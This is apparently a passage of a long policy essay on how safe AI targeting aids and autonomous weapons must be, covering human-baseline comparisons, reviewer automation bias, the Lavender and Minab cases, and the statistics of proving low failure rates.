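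Arkin could reply that wars are fought by tired people, so the machine would actually replace a tired analyst. That is the right comparison for judging whether the machine improves on current practice. But a defence ministry sets its own shifts, and it shouldn't be able to lower the standard for its weapons by overworking its staff. The better baseline is the performance of people with the training, equipment and rest that the ministry could reasonably provide. The ALARP test offers a way to decide what is reasonable, since it requires the ministry to pay for extra analysts unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the errors they would prevent.

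### People with the machine and people without it

Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that the fair comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using traditional ones, not between a machine and a person. This is because people maintain autonomous weapons, decide where to use them and respond when the enemy jams them.

Wood's simplest example is a rifle, which jams more often in a sandy desert than in a laboratory. But a trained marine who keeps clearing out the sand may get better results in the desert than a novice gets in the laboratory. Another example is a missile that homes in on the strongest radio source. It may predictably hit a civilian transmitter if it is fired where such transmitters are operating. Wood blames the people who fired it there, since the missile worked as designed. That is a fair assessment of the missile,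 but a ministry that knows its crews will sometimes be careless should include their carelessness when it estimates how often the weapon will hit the wrong target.

On this view, software worse than a person can still be worth using. If analysts find 84% of tanks, Maven finds 60%, and they miss tanks independently, together they would find about 94%. Analysts and Maven probably miss many of the same well-hidden tanks, so the real figure would be lower, and the analysts would also have to reject objects that Maven wrongly identified as tanks. Software that is better than a person can also make a team worse if people trust it too much and stop checking its results.

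Wood uses the argument against critics who call autonomous weapons unreliable in general, but it works just as well against the weapons' supporters. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". But Maven apparently could be worse than a human in snow. Wood's comparison also means that if one army tests a weapon with well-trained crews and then sells it to an army with worse training, the buyer cannot rely on the seller's results.

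### One mistake, many copies

Identical machines share their flaws, as Scharre pointed out, so a fleet that matches the average human error rate might make all its mistakes about one model of lorry. Everyone who drives that model would be in danger until somebody noticed the flaw, and an enemy who noticed it first could exploit it.

The reply is that engineers can correct identical machines all at once, whereas retraining thousands of soldiers is slow and some of them will forget. Maven's record in Ukraine supports both sides. Retraining worked, but Manson says it took time, and an army can least tolerate delay in the opening days of a war. Comparing averages would not show a ministry when to stop using the machines. A ministry that relies on quick correction should therefore decide in advance how many similar mistakes will lead it to suspend the whole fleet, much as regulators grounded the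 737 MAX after its second crash.

### Who gets hurt?

A lower error rate can still leave some people worse off. Suppose that in 1,000 engagements people make ten mistakes, five that hit their own troops and five that hit civilians. A machine makes eight mistakes, but all of them hit civilians. It makes 20% fewer mistakes than people do but hits civilians 60% more often. It would pass step 3 of the argument but fail Arkin's own condition, which concerns civilian casualties.

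Waymo's figures show how uneven an improvement can be. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, but rear-end collisions causing injury fell by only 48%. Rear-end collisions account for about a sixth of the injury crashes in the human benchmark and nearly half of Waymo's. Both groups are safer than before, so this is no reason to object to Waymo. But if the overall improvement had been smaller, the same unevenness could have left one group in more danger, and the headline figure would not have shown it.

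Read literally, the French rule's requirement of "globally" equivalent safety would let a builder offset a new danger to people living near the line with greater safety for passengers. For weapons, the simplest remedy is to require the machine to do at least as well as people for each group that matters separately, such as civilians, friendly troops and surrendering soldiers. Testing then becomes more expensive because each group needs enough trials of its own, so the list of groups has to be short.

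### More strikes

Step 3 assumes that the machine carries out the same number of engagements as the people it replaces, but armies often buy these systems to carry out more. According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the NGA's director said in 2025 that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, about which targets to choose and which to dismiss.

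If an army halves its error rate and doubles its strikes, it hits the wrong target as often as before. If it carries out five times as many strikes, the error rate has to fall by 80% to keep the number of mistakes constant.

Somalia is the only place where someone has tried to measure what happened. Shabibi's investigation used strike records from the monitoring group Airwars. A summary of the investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike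 accounts for the other 19.

This does not show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration loosened the near-certainty rule for strikes in Somalia and let officers further down the chain of command approve them. The Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used AI. Some may not have, since the special operators there at first found Maven useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus. The figures are better evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, because a large benefit should have been visible, though the looser rules could have hidden a small one.

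Supporters of these systems can reply that more strikes may shorten a war, or replace artillery that would have killed more civilians. Either could be true in a particular war, but the argument then depends on how the war would have gone without the system, which is much harder to establish than an error rate. Britain's driving law handles the equivalent problem with two aims, one for how safely each vehicle drives and one for the safety of the roads as a whole. A ministry could do the same by requiring fewer errors per engagement and limiting the expected number of errors in a campaign.

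### Is making fewer mistakes enough?

Some people reject step 4 even if the machine passes every comparison. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, accepts that the ethical case for autonomous targeting is stronger than its critics usually admit, at least in restricted settings. One such setting might be an area of sea that civilian ships have had time to leave, which is the case Manson says American planners have in mind. Sparrow still thinks something is wrong with letting a machine choose whom to kill, because even an enemy is owed a kind of respect that only another person can show. Lowering the error rate from 2% to 1% does not address this objection, though people who don't share it may find it strange to accept extra deaths so that a human being can be responsible for them.

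Surveys suggest that the public does expect more of machines than of people, at least on the road. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Liu, Yang and Xu asked some of their 499 participants what risk they would accept from self-driving vehicles, and asked others the same about ordinary ones. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as ordinary ones to be tolerable. About half of the participants wanted a risk roughly a hundred times lower than the current one. Waymo's reported record on serious crashes would easily meet the first standard but fall well short of the second.

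Part of this demand may come from vanity. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan found in 2021 that Americans tend to think they drive better than average, so a car only as safe as the average driver seems to them less safe than their own driving. A regulator has no reason to indulge that belief. Reluctance to accept a risk one cannot control is more reasonable, and a person under an armed drone has more cause for it than a person who chose to ride in a taxi.

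For weapons, attitudes depend heavily on what people are told. In two survey experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when doing so would protect US forces. In a later experiment with a large American sample, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found that support depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons were more or less prone to error than those operated by humans. Concern about human dignity, the objection closest to Sparrow's, had a weaker and less certain effect. Many Americans therefore seem to accept something like Arkin's argument, provided that the machine is better. But these experiments asked people whose own side would use the weapon. The people most likely to die from its mistakes live elsewhere and may want a different standard.

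## When a person approves what the machine recommends

A person can reject a decision aid's recommendation before anyone fires, so the aid's error rate is not the same as the error rate of the strikes it leads to. To work out the strikes' error rate from the aid's, an official also needs to know how often the person misses the aid's errors.

### From wrong recommendations to wrong strikes

The expected number of wrong strikes is *N* × *e* × *m*, where *N* is the number of recommendations, *e* is the share that are wrong, and *m* is the chance that a reviewer approves a wrong one. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 10% are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors approves 20 wrong strikes, while one who catches 30% approves 70. If both reviewers use the same software and approve every correct recommendation, about 2% of the first reviewer's strikes are wrong, compared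 with about 7% of the second's.

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Wrong strikes if the reviewer catches 80% | Wrong strikes if the reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 70 |
| 50 | 10 | 35 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 |

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong. If real targets are rare, *e* can be far higher than the share of all objects the software gets wrong.

If a machine wrongly recommends 100 strikes and its reviewers catch 80% of them, 20 wrong strikes go ahead. If the army then halves the machine's errors to 50, but the reviewers relax and catch only 30%, 35 wrong strikes go ahead.

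The catch rate also depends on the kind of error. Suppose half of the 100 wrong recommendations come from an out-of-date database, and the reviewer checks them against the same database. The reviewer catches none of those 50. Even if the reviewer catches 80% of the other 50, 60 of the 100 errors get through. Someone who had tested the reviewer only on detectable errors would have expected 20.

### How often people catch the errors

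Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that signalled when to act. The students with the aid followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time (an *m* of 0.65 in the formula), even though reliable gauges in front of them contradicted those instructions.

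People also tend to miss rare things. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for tools in cluttered images similar to luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. A reviewer is searching for bad recommendations, and a better machine makes those rarer. At Wolfe's rates, a 50-fold cut in the machine's errors, from 50% to 1%, would reduce wrong approvals only about 12-fold. Tests of the software alone would therefore overstate the improvement.

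In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave a military task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's, practised on five images and then classified ten more. They had 10 seconds for easier images and 7 for harder ones, which also hid more of the plane. After most answers, they received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

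Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after a suggestion. The suggestions were right half the time, so they would have differed from about half of anyone's answers, and participants probably switched in nearly half of those cases. The predicted chance of switching after an AI's suggestion was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested, instead of still in testing, raised switching by only about 2 percentage points.

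The experiment does not provide a value for *m*. Switching was often right, particularly since the average participant got only 2.65 of the 5 practice images right, barely better than guessing. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the suggestion, whereas an analyst reviewing a flag usually sees the machine's answer first, which probably makes it harder to disagree. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with the most AI background were right nearly 70% of the time when they changed their answers, compared with about 50% for those with the least, which is encouraging for anyone who trains analysts.

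Experiments with language models have found similar problems among professionals. In a 2023 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants worked on a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of those working without the model reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who had it. In a 2025 trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors who received deliberately wrong advice in half of their cases scored about 73% overall, while those who received only correct advice scored about 85%. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

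These doctors and consultants had minutes to think, and the evidence they needed was in front of them. Targeting staff have more practice at their task, but they may have less time and worse evidence.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew, and ten days later a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Patriot's software followed programmed rules rather than learning from data, but its operators had the same job as an analyst reviewing what an AI has flagged.

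The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the Patriot's, so the crew believed they were the target. A British inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two shootdowns as a cascade of simultaneous human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

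A Pentagon advisory board reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties and that Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriots also engaged two friendly aircraft by mistake, which was about 1 in 20,000 flights but 18% of the Patriots' eleven engagements. Friendly aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that a dangerous share of the alarms were false, and a minute was not enough time for the crews to catch them.

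### Lavender

The best-known accusation that reviewers approved almost everything comes from Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024, describes an AI system that marked suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the army relied almost completely on the system in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people. One said that officers often served as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target to check that the target was a man.

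That check could catch an error only if the software had marked a woman. It would miss a man marked by mistake because of his name or phone. If nine in ten of the people wrongly marked were men, the check would have caught a tenth of the errors.

The Israeli army disputes this account. It says that the system's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). It also denies using AI to identify terrorists and says it reviews targets carefully before strikes, according to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, which summarises a CNN report. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems, but concludes that the army has used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

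The disagreement is partly about what counts as a decision. An officer who looks at a name for 20 seconds and approves a strike has formally made one, so the army could be right that people decide even if the officers are right that they hardly looked. The army could help settle this by publishing how many recommendations its reviewers rejected. If 10% of the recommendations were wrong and reviewers rejected only 1% of them all, they caught at most a tenth of the errors.

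According to +972 Magazine, the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred targets and found the system 90% accurate. This test was better than the one behind many accuracy claims because the staff sampled people whom the system had marked. The result is therefore an estimate of *e*, and the scarcity of real targets cannot inflate it. Even so, a 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could have been about 13%, or 4,800 people, and the check could still have found 10% by chance.

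According to +972, the staff behind the 90% figure checked whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, a much larger group than its fighters, and the system sometimes marked police officers and civil defence workers. Common Dreams reports instead that the other 10% did not belong to Hamas's military wing. The difference matters because working for a government ministry does not make someone a lawful target. The figure also did not measure whether the person was at home when the bomb fell, or who else was there. One officer said the army changed how broadly it defined a Hamas operative as the war went on, and a figure measured under one definition does not apply under a looser one.

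Most importantly, the check measured how accurate the machine was, not how well the reviewers caught its errors. According to +972, the army considered 90% accuracy good enough to stop requiring officers to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. This raised *m* towards 1, so the error rate among approved targets was close to the machine's own.

The army could have spent longer reviewing each name. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At an hour each, 150 officers could get through the list in about a month. That is not much work for an army fighting a major war, and it is hard to argue that this precaution was infeasible unless the targets were urgent. Officers waiting for a suspect to go home could presumably have used some of that time to check who the suspect was.

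+972 reports that the army gave the approval, but does not name any officer who accepted a 10% error rate. An American programme manager would have needed a named official to accept the risk.

### The Iran campaign

The United States used a decision aid at even greater speed in 2026. Central Command, which ran the war against Iran, generated and prioritised about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). It used the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir, with Claude running inside it. Claude is a language model from Anthropic, a company in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Maven also helped planners choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

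A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time available to check each one depends on how many people were reviewing them. With a hundred reviewers on duty at all times, each target could have had more than two hours of one person's attention. Planners had probably also prepared many of the targets before the war. Nobody can work out from the pace what share of errors the reviewers caught without knowing how many people reviewed the list and what they could see.

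Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that people make the final decisions and that AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days, according to The Washington Post (2026). The time saved reduces *m* only if an army uses it to check targets rather than to strike more of them.

Kane and Chaudhry worry that people will defer too much to language models because the models produce articulate, ranked recommendations with precise coordinates. They cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those models date from 2025 or earlier and were answering from memory, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a newer model errs when it reads a target database. The concern about deference is stronger, because a person cannot tell from a coordinate's precision whether it is correct.

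### The school at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher; Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives at least 175. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed war crimes, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

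Reports agree that the original mistake was in US databases, which still listed the school as a military site. Its land had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, but satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground that had appeared years before the attack. According to officials' accounts in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database.

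Accounts differ on whether AI contributed to the deadly strike on a school in Iran. In March, officials told the New York Times that AI was an unlikely cause, as Gizmodo reported. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Later in the year, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that the AI system Maven had recommended the school as a target, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes, summarising that investigation, adds that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike.

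These accounts are compatible. The software apparently passed on an old human error to people who trusted its output or had nothing else to compare it with. There is no public evidence that it misclassified an image of a playground as a barracks. A tester who scored Maven against the military's database would have counted the school as a correct recommendation, and a reviewer who consulted the same database would have agreed.

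Over-trust may not be the whole explanation. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the platform used to develop targets had contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If this is right, staff trusted the machine's targets but disregarded its warnings, which haste explains better than automation bias does.

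It remains unclear whether Claude had any part in ranking the school, how long anyone spent reviewing it, and whether planners without AI would have struck it anyway. The last question is the hardest because the label was years old, and a planner working from a paper list could have found the same label. The strongest argument against the software is probably that it sped up planning. If staff had needed hours to prepare each list of targets, as they had in earlier wars, someone might have looked at a recent photograph.

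The Pentagon could answer some of these questions. Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, but the Pentagon had still not published its conclusions by 23 October. David Petraeus, a retired general, said that day that he believed a human had made the final decision. That does little to clear the software or the process, because a person who approves a bad target from a bad record still makes the final decision. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the strike could not be a blameless mistake because the military had plainly not taken all feasible precautions. The walls and playground were visible, which supports this argument, but it is harder to say who should have looked.

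Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). The Decoder describes a proposal for software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and pass any anomalies to a person. Such a check could catch errors that a reviewer cannot, because it uses different information, but it would not help if officials ignored its warnings too.

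### Should the requirement apply to the tool, the person or the pair?

A limit on the tool's error rate is the easiest requirement to test. It belongs in the supplier's contract, since the supplier controls the software but not the army's staffing. But the limit alone is a poor guide to how many wrong strikes will follow. Lavender's reported 90% accuracy served in practice as such a limit, so the quality of the review was not a factor in the decision.

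Governments that stress human control tend to place the burden on the person who approves the recommendation, as does the law of war, because it requires attackers to verify their targets. But the reviewer rarely decides how many recommendations arrive or which database is on the screen. Blaming a lieutenant who missed an error in a 20-second review would spare the officer who set the time limit. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

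The limit on wrong strikes should therefore apply to the person and the machine together, working at the pace and with the information they will have in war. If the limit is one wrong strike in 1,300, or ten in a campaign the size of the Iran war, and the tool's recommendations are wrong 10% of the time, reviewers would have to catch more than 99% of the errors. No experiment described above gives reason to expect that. If reviewers catch 80%, the tool can be wrong only about once in 260 recommendations to meet the limit.

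Armies can measure the catch rate by slipping known errors into the reviewers' work. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. Doing it in a live strike queue would be reckless unless another safeguard removed every planted target, so most testing would have to take place in exercises. Fifty planted errors can be enough to tell a strong team from a weak one. A team that catches 80% should find about 40 and a team that catches 30% about 15, a gap that luck is very unlikely to produce. The planted errors must include stale records as well as blurry pictures, or the test won't show whether reviewers catch the kind of mistake that led to Minab.

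A defence ministry might object that no two pairs of reviewer and tool are alike, since crews rotate, get tired and learn how the software tends to behave. This is a good reason to keep a separate minimum for the tool, so that the army does not depend entirely on its most alert reviewers. It is also a reason to state the conditions of use in the approval, including the most recommendations each reviewer may handle in an hour. Commanders who want to exceed that limit should have to show that reviewers still catch the same share of errors at the faster pace.

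Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. A new model may make fewer errors than the old one but also different ones, which reviewers have not yet learned to spot. The Pentagon would then have to test its reviewers with each new model before relying on their approval.

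## How much testing a low failure rate requires

Testers need far more trials when the failure they are looking for is rare than when it is common. Fifty planted errors can be enough to tell strong reviewers from weak ones, because both miss errors fairly often.

### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a weapon fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The chance that it completes *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A weapon that fails 1% of the time has a 74% chance of completing 30 trials without a failure, so such a result is weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Over 299 trials, the chance falls to just under 5%. If the weapon completes all 299 without failing, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%.

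For any other failure rate *p*, the number of trials *n* satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The top of this fraction is about −3, and for small *p* the bottom is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. If a ministry makes its limit ten times stricter, it needs about ten times as many trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
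|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion per hour | about 340,000 years | about 540,000 years |

The last row is aviation's limit for each catastrophic failure, and it assumes that testers run one system continuously.

The rule also gives the confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with a set of test results. If an army fires 60 missiles and none fails, the bound is about 4.9%. The true rate could be far lower, but 60 firings are too few to show that.

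One failure raises the number of trials needed by a little more than half. If one of the 60 missiles fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 4.9% to about 7.7%, although only 1.7% of the firings failed. Testers also have to decide in advance how many failures they will allow. Suppose they plan 299 trials, see one failure, and then extend the test to 473. A weapon that fails 1% of the time would pass this improvised test about 7.6% of the time, not 5%. If the developer could instead start the 299-trial test afresh up to ten times, the same weapon, with no improvements, would have a 40% chance of passing at least once.

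The test also often rejects good weapons. A weapon that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To give it an 80% chance of passing, while still rejecting a weapon with a 1% failure rate 95% of the time, testers would need to run about 2,000 trials and allow about 12 failures. A developer might want to pay for the longer test if its weapon was good, but would prefer to take the short test and hope to pass by chance if its weapon was mediocre.

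### Comparing a machine with a person

A ministry that adopts the human-baseline standard usually has to measure two failure rates. Suppose people choose the wrong object in 2% of trials and the machine does so in 1%. Testers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. The usual formula for the number of trials on each side is

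*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With rates of 2% and 1%, *n* is about 2,300, so testers need 2,300 trials of people and 2,300 of the machine. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, small improvements take far more trials to confirm than large ones. If people err 1% of the time and the machine 0.8%, each needs about 35,000 trials.

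The army would need only about 1,300 trials of the machine if it already knew that its people erred exactly 2% of the time, but armies rarely have such a figure. Testers can also reduce the number of trials by showing people and the machine the same images, if both tend to fail on the difficult ones. In the extreme case where the machine errs only on images that people also get wrong, about 800 images would be enough. With either method, the ministry would need about three times as many trials if it wanted separate results for civilians, friendly troops and surrendering soldiers.

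### How many miles for a driverless car?

The best-known use of this arithmetic is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, which the RAND research institute published in 2016. At the time, Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

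Showing an improvement would take much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars caused 20% fewer deaths than people, it would take 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of confirming it, or about 500 years of driving for the same hundred cars. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. These figures are optimistic because Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known. Reported injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so confirming a 20% improvement would take fewer miles, 161 million for injuries and 65 million for crashes. They concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

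For injuries, this pessimism is out of date. Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, well over the 161 million, and the 82% reduction it reports takes far fewer miles to confirm than a 20% reduction would. An independent study of about 50 million of those miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a gap too large to be plausibly due to luck.

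There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed 275 million in July, but that distance is enough only if nobody died. Its published crash rates combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether anyone did. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. A single death would raise the required mileage to about 435 million. At 4 million miles a week, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years, though a growing fleet or a larger improvement would shorten that. The national rate may also be the wrong comparison, since Waymo's cars use only pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026).

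Waymo drove these miles after releasing its cars, but Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion was about what a developer can show before release, and it still holds for deaths. Another RAND article, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many of the cars were in use.

### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

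Two papers published in 1993 argue that testing can never establish the lowest failure rates that engineers ask of software: *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini. Both are about software written by hand, but the argument does not depend on how the software was produced.

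Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control system that is allowed at most a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Littlewood and Strigini defend such strict targets. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, and a critical system fails on average once in a billion hours, there is about a 10% chance that it will fail on at least one of them, and each aircraft has many such systems.

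The next premise is that only failure-free running in realistic conditions counts as direct evidence. Software usually fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than from too much of some measurable stress, so a harsh test in one environment does not establish how reliable the same program will be in a milder one. Bridge engineers, by contrast, can overload a bridge and infer that it will carry lighter traffic.

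The third premise concerns how long testing takes. Butler and Finelli's flight-control system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Ten copies tested at the same time would take an average of about 114,000 years to produce a first failure. Butler and Finelli thought test budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies, but even 10,000 would need 114 years.

They found an exception that matters for weapons. Testing takes much less time if a system makes few decisions and testers can run them much faster than they arise in use. A system that receives one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. This does not help with flight control, where the software handles ten or more inputs every second. Testers must also check whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

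The last premise is that no other evidence can fill the gap, and it is the one most open to dispute. Engineers have several candidates:

- **Finding and fixing faults.** Frequent faults appear early in testing, so the remaining ones become harder and harder to find. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total test time rose almost twelvefold while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it has not is to run the repaired program for a long time.
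- **Several programs that vote.** Separate teams can each write a version of the same program and let the versions vote on every output but, as with two target-recognition systems that must agree, this works well only if they make different mistakes. When researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Engineers could also test for 100 years without seeing a joint failure and still have a system more than 300 times less reliable than they had calculated.
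- **The developer's record.** If a company has met its target on all of its last ten projects, and nothing else is known about its methods, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it an 11 in 12 chance of meeting the next one. That leaves an 8% chance of missing it, which is no basis for a claim of one in a billion.
- **Mathematical proof.** A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong about the world.

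Combining these kinds of evidence should give more confidence than any of them alone. Littlewood and Strigini agree, but think the gain falls far short of what is needed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that such reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

This argument does not rule out extremely reliable software. American telephone exchanges reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, and engineers know this because many exchanges ran for a long time. The argument is about what anybody can know before a system goes into use. It seems correct for failure rates like one in a billion, and two decades of better computers would not change it, because more processing power would not supply the missing evidence.

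The difficulty of testing matters much less at the failure rates relevant to most weapons. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, because a conservative design that is safer for its crew may be easier for an enemy to defeat. British nuclear guidelines of the time also avoided the problem by never assuming that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so other safeguards had to supply the remaining safety. Testers can check a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by running about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is a lot but possible for a shutdown system in a simulator. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory, argues similarly in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case,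 though probably not in every case. Where they can, he thinks that merely following a standard may cause them to miss chances to reduce risk, and so fail to make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

### Starting from what engineers already believe

A developer could object that the 3/*p* rule ignores what engineers already know about a weapon. They have usually analysed the design, tested its parts and built similar systems before. Bayesian statistics can take that knowledge into account. The engineer starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then updates it with the test results.

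A Bayesian calculation also gives the chance that this particular weapon meets the limit, which is probably what the official who signs the approval wants to know. The earlier method does not give that chance. Its "95% confidence" means that a weapon exactly at the limit would pass the test only 5% of the time, not that the weapon has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

Suppose a weapon is either good, failing once in 100,000 trials, or bad, failing once in 100, and it completes 60 trials without a failure. A bad weapon would do this 55% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the weapon is good. An engineer who thought beforehand that the weapon had a 50% chance of being bad should now put that chance at about 35%. One who began at 10% should put it at about 6%, so most of this engineer's confidence in the weapon comes from the initial estimate rather than the trials.

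Littlewood and Strigini show how little a failure-free test can establish about very low failure rates. Under one model of complete prior ignorance, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has an even chance of running for another *t* without failing. After 1,000 such hours, its chance of lasting a further million is about 0.1%. In one of their examples, for the same 1,000 hours to raise an engineer's estimate of that chance to 50%, the engineer must already have put it at 46% before the test.

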